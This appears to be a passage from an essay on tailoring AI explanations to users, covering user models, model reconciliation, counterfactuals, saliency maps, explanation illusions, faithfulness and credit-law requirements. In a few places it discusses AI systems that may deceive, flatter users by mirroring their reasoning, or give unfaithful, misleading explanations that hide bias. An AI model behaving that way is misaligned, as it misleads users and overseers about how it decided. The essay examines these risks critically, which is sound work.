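| What she knows | Her finances, her form, the letter of refusal | Tell her things she wrote on the form herself |
| What she expected | Approval, because she has never missed a repayment | Praise her repayment record and leave her as puzzled as before |
| Her vocabulary | "Debts", but not "debt-to-income ratio" | Give a correct answer that she can't follow |
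| Her purpose | To apply again next year | Name a change that would take five years |
| The relation she accepts | A change that would have been enough for approval | Name the largest influence on her score |

The last part doesn't follow from the other four. Two applicants could know the same things, have expected the same result, use the same words and both plan to apply again. One might still want to hear what to change, while the other wants the bank's rule so that she can work it out herself. Most systems with a user model store what the user knows or expects, but their designers choose the relation for everybody.

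### Leaving links out of a causal chain

MYCIN, an early medical program, could show doctors its rules, but these often left out the medical reasoning behind them. For one kind of blood infection, it recommended two drugs together. The rule was enough to reach the right choice, but it left out the fact that the drugs work better in combination, which an expert would know but a student might not. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter based on Wallis and Shortliffe's 1982 paper, describes a prototype that adjusts its explanations to the individual doctor or student.

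The user rates her own expertise from 1 to 10, and the system's builders score every medical concept for complexity and importance. When the system explains a causal chain, it always mentions the first and last concepts. It mentions a concept in between if its complexity lies between the user's rating and an upper limit, normally two points above that rating, or if its importance is at least two points above her rating. It skips the other concepts and links the ones on either side of them.

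Suppose a user asks how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones. The table shows the whole causal chain and which concepts the system would mention to her.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Rating 3 | Rating 3, more detail | Rating 6 | Rating 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | no | no | no | no |
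| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The columns for ratings 3 and 6 match the sample dialogues in the chapter. The column for rating 1 shows what the same rules would give a complete beginner, who would hear about six concepts, including one with a complexity of 7. Someone who rated herself 3 would hear about only three. A low rating lowers the threshold for importance as well as for complexity, so the least expert user gets one of the longer explanations, which may be unintended.

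Every version is a causal chain, and the rating determines only which links the user sees. The program changes its approach when the evidence runs from effect to cause. If a doctor asks why bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down, the program describes how the breakdown would produce bilirubin, then lists other possible sources, such as the mother's blood after an injury. This is a sensible way to defend an inference, but the type of rule in the knowledge base determines when the program uses it, and the doctor can't control that. Wallis and Shortliffe left to future research the task of finding out why a user had asked a question.

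### Parts for experts, processes for novices

Wallis and Shortliffe's program varies how much information it gives the user. A few years later, Cécile Paris found that human writers also vary the kind of information they give. For *Description Strategies for Naive and Expert Users* (1985), she studied descriptions of devices such as telephones and telescopes in adult encyclopaedias, junior encyclopaedias and school textbooks, taking about fifteen examples from each book. She later added two car manuals, one for professional mechanics and one for novices.

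Paris labelled each sentence by its role, such as listing an object's parts, giving a property or stating a cause, and looked for patterns. Most of the adult entries and the mechanics' manual listed the parts of the device and then described each in turn. The junior entries, the textbooks and the novices' manual didn't fit this pattern or any other she knew of. She eventually noticed that they mainly traced the process by which the device works.

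Two encyclopedia entries on the telephone show the difference. The entry in *Collier's Encyclopedia* begins by saying that the handset consists of a receiver and a transmitter, then describes their components and properties. It mentions only briefly that the diaphragm's vibration varies the resistance of some carbon granules. The entry in *Britannica Junior* begins with somebody speaking. The sound waves push a disc inwards, the disc presses grains of carbon together, the electricity finds an easier path through them, and a stronger current flows down the line.

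Paris suggests that this is because an expert can work out how the parts interact, so she doesn't need a description of the process. A novice can't work this out from a list of parts alone. If so, the reader's knowledge affects the kind of information she needs as well as the amount.

TAILOR, the program in Paris's *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), follows the same policy. Its user model lists the devices the user knows and the basic concepts she understands, such as electricity. TAILOR describes a device by its parts if she knows the device, a broader class it belongs to, or at least half of its functionally important parts. Otherwise it traces the process by which the device works. It then applies a similar test to each part. For a user who knows about loudspeakers but not microphones, it lists the parts of a telephone, traces how the transmitter (a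 kind of microphone) turns sound into current, and then lists the properties of the receiver (a kind of loudspeaker). Paris found a similar mix of the two kinds of description in a chemical encyclopaedia's entry on the infrared spectrometer.

The text analysis is fairly good evidence about what writers do. Readers of junior encyclopaedias are younger as well as less knowledgeable, which could explain part of the difference, but the two car manuals differ in the same way and were presumably both for adults. The analysis is weaker evidence about what readers need, since Paris says she didn't set out to study how effective the texts were for different people.

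TAILOR is a rare program that switches between kinds of explanation, but it infers the kind entirely from what the user knows, though the right kind also depends on the user's goal. A novice ordering a spare part needs a list of parts, and a telephone engineer may want to follow the process in an unusual design. Paris acknowledges that someone who wants to buy a device needs different information from someone who wants to repair it, but she leaves goals out and assumes that every user wants to understand how the device works.

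TAILOR also takes its user model as given. After each description, it updates the model with the objects it has just described, although the user may not have understood the description. Paris mentions that if someone asks the same question twice, the first answer probably assumed too much. Such clues could help correct the model, but she thought inferring a user's expertise from them would be hard.

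### The smallest correction that makes a plan sensible

Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. Even a user who knows a great deal may find a robot's plan odd because she is mistaken about what the robot can do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as correcting her beliefs until the plan makes sense to her.

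Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the robot's model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Let $\mathcal{M}^H$ be the person's model of the same task. A plan $\pi$ has cost $C(\pi,\mathcal{M})$ in a model $\mathcal{M}$, which is infinite if the plan wouldn't reach the goal in that model. The lowest cost of any plan in $\mathcal{M}$ is $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ has the lowest cost in $\mathcal{M}^R$ but not in $\mathcal{M}^H$.

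An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which brings one item in $\mathcal{M}^H$ into line with $\mathcal{M}^R$. If the corrected model is $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, the explanation is complete when

$$C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal{M}})=C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The person now agrees that no plan is better than the robot's. The preferred explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections.

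One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block from one place to another. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The user knows none of this. Suppose that plans are compared by their number of actions. The robot's plan has four: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move and put the block down.

| What the person believes | Cheapest plan in her model | Its cost | Cost of the robot's plan in her model |
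|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can simply move | pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a low torso | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | infinite |
| Moving requires a low torso, and tucking lowers it | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | 4 |

The single correction in the second row is enough to make the robot's plan optimal. But if she later learns that the torso has to be low, she will think the robot has forgotten to crouch, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues also define an explanation that no further true correction can undo. The smallest one for Fetch has the two corrections in the last row.

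Even after that explanation, she could reasonably ask why the robot tucked its arm rather than just crouching, because crouching without tucking would also cost 4 in her corrected model. The definition requires only that no plan cost less than the robot's, and none does. An explanation can therefore be complete by the definition and still not answer her question if her contrast class contains a plan with the same cost.

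Their experiments measured how well a computer could find such explanations. They made the person's model by randomly deleting items from the robot's model. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. But for one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

The method also relies on strong assumptions about the user. The program has her model from the start, in the same formal language as its own, so she has a word for everything the robot might mention. The method also assumes that she plans as well as the robot does and accepts a plan as soon as she sees that it is optimal. The latter is an assumption about her relevance relation. A warehouse worker may not care how many steps a plan takes but want to know whether the arm could hit her. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024)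 still uses optimality as the test.

In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the two models can agree on any chosen property of a decision, so a designer could replace "is optimal" with "keeps the arm away from people". Someone still has to find out which property the user cares about. The survey also cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory, which suggests that people don't judge the size of an explanation by counting corrections.

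*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) suggests that the model could also include preferences and criteria. This is awkward because the corrections only change the person's model to match the robot's. If the worker's model includes her view that a swinging arm is never worth the time it saves, the program could make its plan optimal by replacing her view with its own, which would be persuasion rather than explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues say that she could negotiate instead, for example to change the robot's model, but their algorithms don't cover this.

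### Surprise as a clue to the answer

The bank's applicant doesn't have a whole plan in mind, but she too may be asking because something she believed turned out to be wrong. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) say that a person asks why when her beliefs didn't lead her to expect the result. They call the problem of how to revise those beliefs her conundrum, and an adequate explanation has to solve it.

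Let $f$ be the bank's model, and split the applicant's record into $a$, the features she thinks the bank considers, and $b$, the rest. The bank's decision was $f(a,b)=\text{refuse}$. Her beliefs could have failed her in two ways:

- **Her picture was incomplete.** She thought that $b$ made no difference. The explanation must then contain a change to $b$ that would have reversed the decision, so that $f(a,b')=\text{approve}$.
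- **Her picture was mistaken.** She knew which features mattered but was wrong about what the bank required. The explanation must then contain a change to $a$, so that $f(a',b)=\text{approve}$.

Suppose $a$ is her income and debts, and $b$ is her time in her job. If she didn't know that the bank looked at her job, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she had started ten months earlier. If she thought that debts of 18,000 were low enough, it should tell her that the limit for her was 16,000. Both statements are true, so the bank can't tell which one will help unless it knows what she believed. Asher and colleagues also limit how far the changed case may be from the real one, because a case that is too different is no longer about her.

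An explanation can solve a user's conundrum but still mislead her. In their example, a woman earning 50,000 euros is refused a loan, and the bank says she would have got it if she had earned 100,000. It may also be true that a man earning 50,000 would have got it. If so, either change would reverse the decision, and a bank that wants to hide its bias can mention only her salary. They therefore add a fairness condition that requires the explanation to reveal any prejudicial factor that affects her, even if she suspected nothing. This condition doesn't depend on the user model, which is an advantage when the user has no way of knowing what to ask.

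Asher and colleagues' account of when people ask why seems too narrow. Someone who expects her bus to be late, because it always is, can still ask why it is late. An applicant might expect a refusal because the bank had refused her neighbours, and still want to know what counted against her. According to Asher and colleagues, she already has an answer because her beliefs predicted the result, and if she wants to know whether her reasons matched the bank's, that is a different question, not a why-question. In van Fraassen's scheme, her question is an ordinary why-question, with refusal as the topic and approval as the alternative. A system that explained only surprising results would not answer it.

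The form of the answer is fixed here too. Asher and colleagues use counterfactuals because these are compact and easy to grasp, and the user's beliefs determine which counterfactual she gets. A regulator who asked for a justification would also get a counterfactual.

### Predicting what a user will conclude

Telling someone which of their beliefs was wrong helps only if they draw the right conclusion from it. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) try to predict what people conclude from a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected an AI system's classification.

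In their theory, people start by assuming that the AI will classify an image as they would. When they see the map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible label. If it looks like their own map for "quill", they become more confident that the AI chose "quill". Let $c$ be a label, $x$ the image and $e$ the map. The person's belief after seeing the map is

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

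$P(c\mid x)$ is what she expected without a map, and the other factor depends on how similar the map is to $e_c$, the one that people would draw for that label:

$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e_c))\big]$$

The similarity is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the effect falls off as the maps become less alike.

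In an invented example, an image contains both a toaster and a quill. People give a probability of 0.7 that the AI said "toaster" and 0.3 that it said "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.4 to the maps people draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to those they draw for "quill". If $\lambda$ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{5(0.8-0.4)}$, or about 7.4. The probability of "quill" then rises from 0.3 to about 0.76.

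Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels the AI had given. One group of 46 people saw maps, and another group of 41 did not. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, which gave the researchers $e_c$.

Without maps, people expected the AI to be right 73 per cent of the time, although it was right on only a third of the images. The maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate on the images the AI got wrong, but slightly less accurate on those it got right. Accuracy rose by an average of 8 points across all the images, but the maps made predictions less accurate on 33 of the 89.

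The theory's predictions for each image had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how well people did. This is a strong correlation, but some of it may come from the first factor, people's expectations, because the researchers measured these directly and a map often changes them only a little. Yang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis. In a planned comparison, which is more informative, the full theory predicted people's answers significantly better than their expectations alone did, so the theory captures something about how people use the maps.

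A designer could use this to reject bad explanations before anybody sees them. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from the label of a portable X-ray machine in the corner of the image. A clinician would have highlighted the lungs, so a map that highlights the corner should make her doubt that the model predicted pneumonia. She would be wrong about the prediction, but only because the map correctly showed her that the model doesn't rely on the evidence she would use. The designer needs to decide whether he wants her to learn what the model predicted or how it reached that prediction. Conversely, a map that resembles the one she would have drawn may convince her that the model agrees with her, whether or not the map is faithful.

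The theory comes closer than the planning work to modelling a user's standard, because it measures which explanations people would themselves give. But participants could only mark regions of an image, so the experiment shows where people look for a reason but not whether they wanted a region, a rule or a similar image. It also averaged over many people, so to predict one clinician's conclusions, the designer would have to collect her own drawings or assume she is typical.

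### Language models that guess who they are talking to

Harding and colleagues' speaker, who could explain Alice's tan by mentioning Rome, has to know what the listener believes and what the listener has to decide. In the older programs, somebody had to enter such facts by hand. A language model can try to infer them from the conversation and revise its guess after every reply.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability to help people understand AI systems. Over several turns of conversation, the language model infers what the user understands and uses this to decide what to explain next, much as a good teacher does. The user also comes to understand the model better. Most existing methods instead inspect a model's internals without its help.

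They admit that a conversation may be less complete than an inspection, and that it suits high-stakes cases poorly if the model might be deceptive. A conversation is also difficult to evaluate because the user's replies help determine the explanation. Two people who start with the same question may get different explanations, and a researcher can't easily tell whether one of them did better because of the method or because she asked better questions.

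In principle, such a conversation could fill in all five parts of the user model. If the applicant says "I know my debts are high, but I want to know whether that's a fair reason", she reveals something she knows and the relation she has in mind. The proposal doesn't show how often a language model would detect this information.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) provides a better measurement of how well language models guess personal facts. The researchers gave models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they can probably do better now.

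But a person's income or sex says little about what she would accept as an answer. Suppose that half of the bank's customers have a degree, and that 60 per cent of those with a degree want a rule, while 60 per cent of those without one want a counterfactual. A chatbot guesses correctly whether a customer has a degree 85 per cent of the time, and chooses the explanation that suits her group. It will give her the kind she wants with a probability of

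$$0.85\times 0.6+0.15\times 0.4=0.57$$

Tossing a coin would give 0.5. These figures are invented, but the same will happen whenever the group is only loosely connected to the relation. The chatbot may be very good at guessing who she is but still do hardly better than chance at guessing what she wants to know.

The mistakes could also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a chatbot takes short, misspelt messages as a sign of little education, it may give the applicant a simple tip about her debts and never mention her postcode. She would have no reason to object, because she wouldn't know what other customers hear. Paris's design avoids some of this by recording which devices a user knows instead of assigning her to a type.

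Letting the user see the guess would also help. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted an open language model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from its internal state. They built a display that shows these estimates during a conversation and lets the user change them. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates, and the display helped them notice biased answers. A bank could do the same for the parts of the user model that matter more to an explanation, with a line such as "You seem to want to know what to change before you apply again. Is that right?"

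A chatbot that knows what a user expects can also flatter her. If Yang and colleagues are right, people take an explanation that resembles their own as a sign that the system agrees with them. A chatbot that has learned how a clinician reasons could describe every diagnosis in her terms, and she would trust it for reasons unrelated to how it works. The user model should therefore affect which true statements the chatbot selects and how it words them, and a separate check on faithfulness should not use the user model.

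The designer can test a chatbot's picture of a user's relevance relation the way he tested his own specification with the clinician, by having the chatbot predict the user's verdicts before she gives them. He should compare its score with that of a simple rule that predicts she will accept whatever most other users accepted. If the chatbot does no better than the rule, its picture of her adds nothing to what the bank already knew about its customers in general.

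## Should the designer adopt the standard the user holds?

A designer who can predict which explanations a clinician will accept could give her those. The clinician knows what she has to decide, and an explanation she rejects is no use to her, even if it is accurate. But her acceptance shows only that the explanation seems right to her. If people often accept explanations that teach them nothing, a designer who follows their standard may satisfy users who then make bad decisions.

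### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand how things work until they try to explain them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

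Participants claimed to understand more before they wrote an explanation than afterwards, an overestimate psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In two of the original studies, it was about half a standard deviation. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Expertise doesn't always prevent this. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday things such as wifi.

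Some of the illusion may come from an ambiguity in the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. So a loan officer who says she understands the bank's model may mean only that she knows how to use it.

Explanations of AI systems can make users feel they understand a system better than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a model after seeing its explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested explanations from a system that answers questions about pictures. Participants struggled to use them to work out what the system could and couldn't do, even in a simple case. *Not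 All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people also mistake the feeling of understanding for an ability to change the outcome. An applicant who learns that her age counted against her might feel more in control, although she can't change her age.

A designer can borrow Rozenblit and Keil's procedure for his interviews. After the clinician accepts an explanation, he asks her to explain the model's result in her own words, then asks again whether the explanation answered her question. If she changes her mind, her first judgment was probably not a good guide to her relevance relation.

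### Details that add nothing

People also give explanations credit for irrelevant detail. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants saw the same explanations with an added remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe that explained nothing further.

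The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts', and it lowered experts' ratings of good explanations.

Later results are more mixed. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings online from 430 people, and the neuroscience helped mostly with the less expert. But when they gave the curse of knowledge example to 887 biology and biochemistry students over fifteen years, on a scale from −2 to 2, the neuroscience did more harm than good:

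| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

This was only one example, and the ratings varied a lot from year to year. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. Things other than neuroscience can also improve ratings. People in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found longer explanations more satisfying, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people like explanations that include an empty label for the thing explained.

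A bank that chose its wording by customer ratings might well tell the applicant that "a deep neural pattern in your debt profile" lowered her score. The designer can prevent this by writing into $R$ that every part of an explanation must make a difference, as he did for the clinician. He should keep that condition even though users rate padded explanations higher.

### When people prefer the less helpful explanation

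A designer can fairly easily exclude padding, but it is harder to know what to do when people prefer one legitimate kind of explanation and make better decisions with another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found such a case in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020).

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each plate's nutrients, and it was wrong about six. It explained half of its answers by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the terms used for the refused loan, the similar plates were precedents, and the list identified the inputs the AI had used.

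In one experiment, 183 people had to predict what an AI would say about the fat content of meals. They trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates of food. In a second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice. This time they trusted and preferred the explanations that listed ingredients, but they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. For instance, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared its examples with the photograph could see what had gone wrong.

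If a designer had asked these people which kind of explanation they wanted, their answers would have depended on the task. Asking those who were doing the real task would have led the designer to choose the kind that hid more mistakes.

In a third study, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they made decisions. They concluded that talking may have made participants think harder. The same could happen in an elicitation interview. A clinician who compares seven candidate explanations in a quiet office may accept some that she wouldn't read properly when working at two in the morning.

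Machine learning experts might seem a safer group to follow. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven data scientists use one of two popular tools. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The model used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

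One problem was that the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The model's predictions therefore jumped at 38, and the tools' charts showed the jump. Only four of the eleven participants raised any doubt about the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same thing.

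On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because many other people used them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

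Participants in both studies worked with an unfamiliar dataset, and people might be more careful with their own data. Still, a designer couldn't have used these experts' approval to tell a correct chart from a scrambled one.

### Why not hypnotise the user?

If trust were the only aim, the best explanation might be a false one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) asks why we shouldn't give oncologists a hypnotising explanation if we only want more of them to trust an AI's diagnoses.

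Kim doesn't want to solve this by ignoring the audience. A paper on chromosomes may correctly explain Down's syndrome, but it is useless to a small child who asks why his brother has it. Kim therefore says that an explanation is good to the extent that it enables its audience to understand "x because y", and sets three conditions for understanding:

- The audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
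- The explanation is reasonably accurate, meaning that it corresponds to how the AI works.
- The audience's correct answers aren't due to luck.

In one of Kim's examples, a black applicant suspects discrimination after a bank's AI turns him down for a mortgage. A representative of the bank submits ten invented applications of equal quality, five from white applicants and five from black ones. The AI accepts all the white applicants but only two of the black ones. Further investigation shows that the AI had associated African American names with poor districts, and poverty with failure to repay. Kim would test whether the applicant understands this explanation by asking him what would have happened if his name had sounded more like a white person's.

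The applicant could guess the answer half the time, so Kim recommends asking several questions. Someone guessing on five independent questions, each with two possible answers, gets them all right only about 3 per cent of the time. But this applicant suspected discrimination from the start, so he could probably have answered correctly before he heard the explanation. The bank should also ask him the questions beforehand and count only the improvement.

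The bank has to run the model with the changed inputs and mark his answers against the results. Suppose it falsely told him that his income was the problem. If it marked his answers against that explanation, he could pass by repeating it.

The hypnotised oncologist fails Kim's test because she trusts the AI but can't say what would change its diagnosis. If hypnosis enabled her to answer such questions correctly, she would have learned something true about the model. So Kim's account is only partly subjective. Audiences differ in what they can grasp, but the model determines whether their answers are correct.

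Kim's test suits some relevance relations much better than others. It can show that someone has learned from an explanation how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. But a regulator could predict every decision the bank's model makes and still not know whether its refusals are justified. A designer whose user wants something other than how outputs depend on inputs needs a different test.

### Faithfulness as a separate check

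The specification approach has a simpler reply to the hypnotist. The user decides only what kind of answer she wants, and the designer checks separately that the answer is true of the model. An explainer may then give her the explanation $A$ only if

$$R(A,\langle P,X\rangle)\ \text{ and }\ F(A,N,x)$$

where $F(A,N,x)$ means that $A$ is faithful to the model $N$ for the case $x$. The user helps to write $R$ but has no say in $F$. An astrologer can ask for a horoscope (the case that Kitcher and Salmon worried about), but no horoscope will pass the second test unless the model used the positions of the planets.

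The difficulty of checking $F$ depends on whether $A$ is about the model's output or its internal workings. The designer can check "With debts of 16,000 the model would have approved you" by running the model once. He may have no way to check "The model treated your debts as a sign that you might lose your job", because that describes what happens inside the model. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem: we usually have no independent record of how a model reached its output to compare an explanation against.

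Schuster and Boge suggest looking for agreement instead. Several methods should give the same explanation in comparable contexts, they argue, because the methods are unlikely to share the same errors. But two methods that use only the model's outputs could both wrongly attribute an effect of the applicant's postcode to her debts if the two are correlated. Schuster and Boge therefore also require each method to be consistent across related cases. If an explainer attributes one applicant's result to her debts and a nearly identical applicant's result to income, although the model treats both applicants in the same way, the explainer is unreliable even when other methods agree with it.

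Faithfulness also competes with readability. The most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which nobody could read. Schuster and Boge cite Anders Søgaard's way of expressing the compromise, which is to choose the simplified model $g$ that minimises a weighted sum:

$$\lambda\,D(g,N)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{size}(g)$$

Here $D(g,N)$ measures how far $g$ departs from the original model $N$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts relative to size. They think researchers looking for faults need more faithful explanations, while someone deciding whether to trust a prediction would generally prefer a more abstract one. She may well prefer it, but this seems a poor reason to give it to her. A simpler explanation might leave out that the model relied on the portable X-ray machine, and then she would trust a diagnosis she ought to doubt. It would be safer to let her limit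 the length of the explanation and have the designer set a maximum for $D$.

Checking faithfulness separately doesn't help when no explanation can be both faithful and acceptable to the user. A clinician may want a medical mechanism from a network that has only learned which findings tend to occur together, so no true description of the network has that form. The designer can tell her this and offer a mechanism from a textbook, labelled as medicine and not as the model's reasoning, or he can build a different model that suits $R$. He shouldn't let the explainer produce something that only resembles a mechanism.

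Language models make this temptation much stronger because they can write an explanation in any form the user likes. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply is more generated text, not a record of the computation. Greco and colleagues remark that personalised explanations from such models still have low faithfulness. A chatbot that guesses what each user wants could explain the same refusal to the adviser with a rule, to the applicant with a counterfactual and to the regulator with an argument, and all three explanations could be false.

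The designer can catch some of these errors by experiment. Suppose a language model refuses the loan and explains that the bank turns down anyone who owes more than 40 per cent of a year's income. He lowers the applicant's debts to 15,000 and runs the model again. If it still refuses her and now gives another reason, the debts weren't decisive. He then restores her debts and changes only her postcode. If the model approves her, its explanation left out something that mattered. He should repeat each test several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. Passing these tests doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because he may not have changed the input that made the difference.

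### Reasons that the law requires

Sometimes neither the user nor the designer is free to choose $R$. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The lender can't just say that they failed to reach the required score.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, a reason must be a factor that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender has to name it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car. If the bank's model really did give higher scores for capital letters, the bank would have to say so, however absurd it sounded to her. The regulation therefore has its own faithfulness requirement. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Time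 in present job" would probably satisfy the regulation, although it doesn't tell her how long would have been enough.

Even this legal standard leaves part of the question open. For lenders that use points, the commentary offers two ways of choosing the principal reasons. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the figures are these:

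| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Time in job | 10 | 25 | 30 |

A rejected applicant is 10 points short on debts and 15 short on time in her job when compared with applicants who narrowly passed, so the bank would list her job first. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 short on debts and 20 short on time in her job, so her debts would come first. Both answers are true, and the bank may give either one without asking which group she wants to be compared with.

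Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act is less specific about the form of a reason. It gives people a right to an explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems significantly affect them in ways they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include judging whether individuals are creditworthy. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

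An applicant might never think to ask about the system's role. She wants to know about her debts, but if she complains, it may matter a great deal whether a loan officer considered her case or simply approved the computer's output. But "meaningful" presumably means meaningful to her, and a designer who has interviewed applicants can better judge that. In both legal systems he can treat the law as a minimum, so that the applicant's standard can add to the required explanation but can't remove anything from it.

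### One refusal and three people

Suppose the bank's model exactly follows the adviser's rule about debt and time in a job. Three people ask why the model refused the applicant, and each needs a different relation.

| Who asks | Relation | Answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A change that would have been enough for approval | "Debts of 16,000 or less" | Run the model with the lower figure |
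| Loan officer | A rule that covers this case and others | "It refuses anyone with debts over 40 per cent of income and under two years in the job" | Compare it with the model's decisions on many applications |
| Regulator | A justification of the rule | "Such borrowers default too often" | Examine the record of past loans |

The applicant's answer would mislead the loan officer. Asher and colleagues point out that a counterfactual about one person typically holds only for that person. Someone who earns 30,000 and has been in her job for a year would have to owe no more than 12,000, so an officer who told her to aim for 16,000 would be wrong.

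The loan officer's and the applicant's interests also conflict. Now that the applicant knows the limit, she could move 2,000 of her 18,000 debt into her brother's name for a month and apply again, so the officer would rather have told her only that her debts were "too high". Precise explanations do make this kind of evasion easier, but the bank can deal with it by checking for sudden changes in debt. If the designer let the officer's preference decide what applicants hear, honest applicants wouldn't learn the limit either.

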